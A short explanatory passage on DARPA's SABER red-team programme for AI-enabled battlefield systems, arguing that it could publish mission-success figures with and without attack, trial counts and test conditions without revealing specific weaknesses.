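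In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems in operational conditions. This could produce the evidence a score needs, because attacks on a whole system in use could show whether a loss of accuracy changes the mission, which tests on image collections can't do.

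Such a team could publish some of its results without exposing a weakness. The most useful release would give the chance of mission success with and without the attack, the number of trials in each condition, and whether each figure came from live tests or simulation. It wouldn't have to name the weapon or describe the attack. Researchers could then compare each measured drop in mission success with the loss of accuracy that caused it, and see how often ranking attacks by accuracy puts them in the wrong order.
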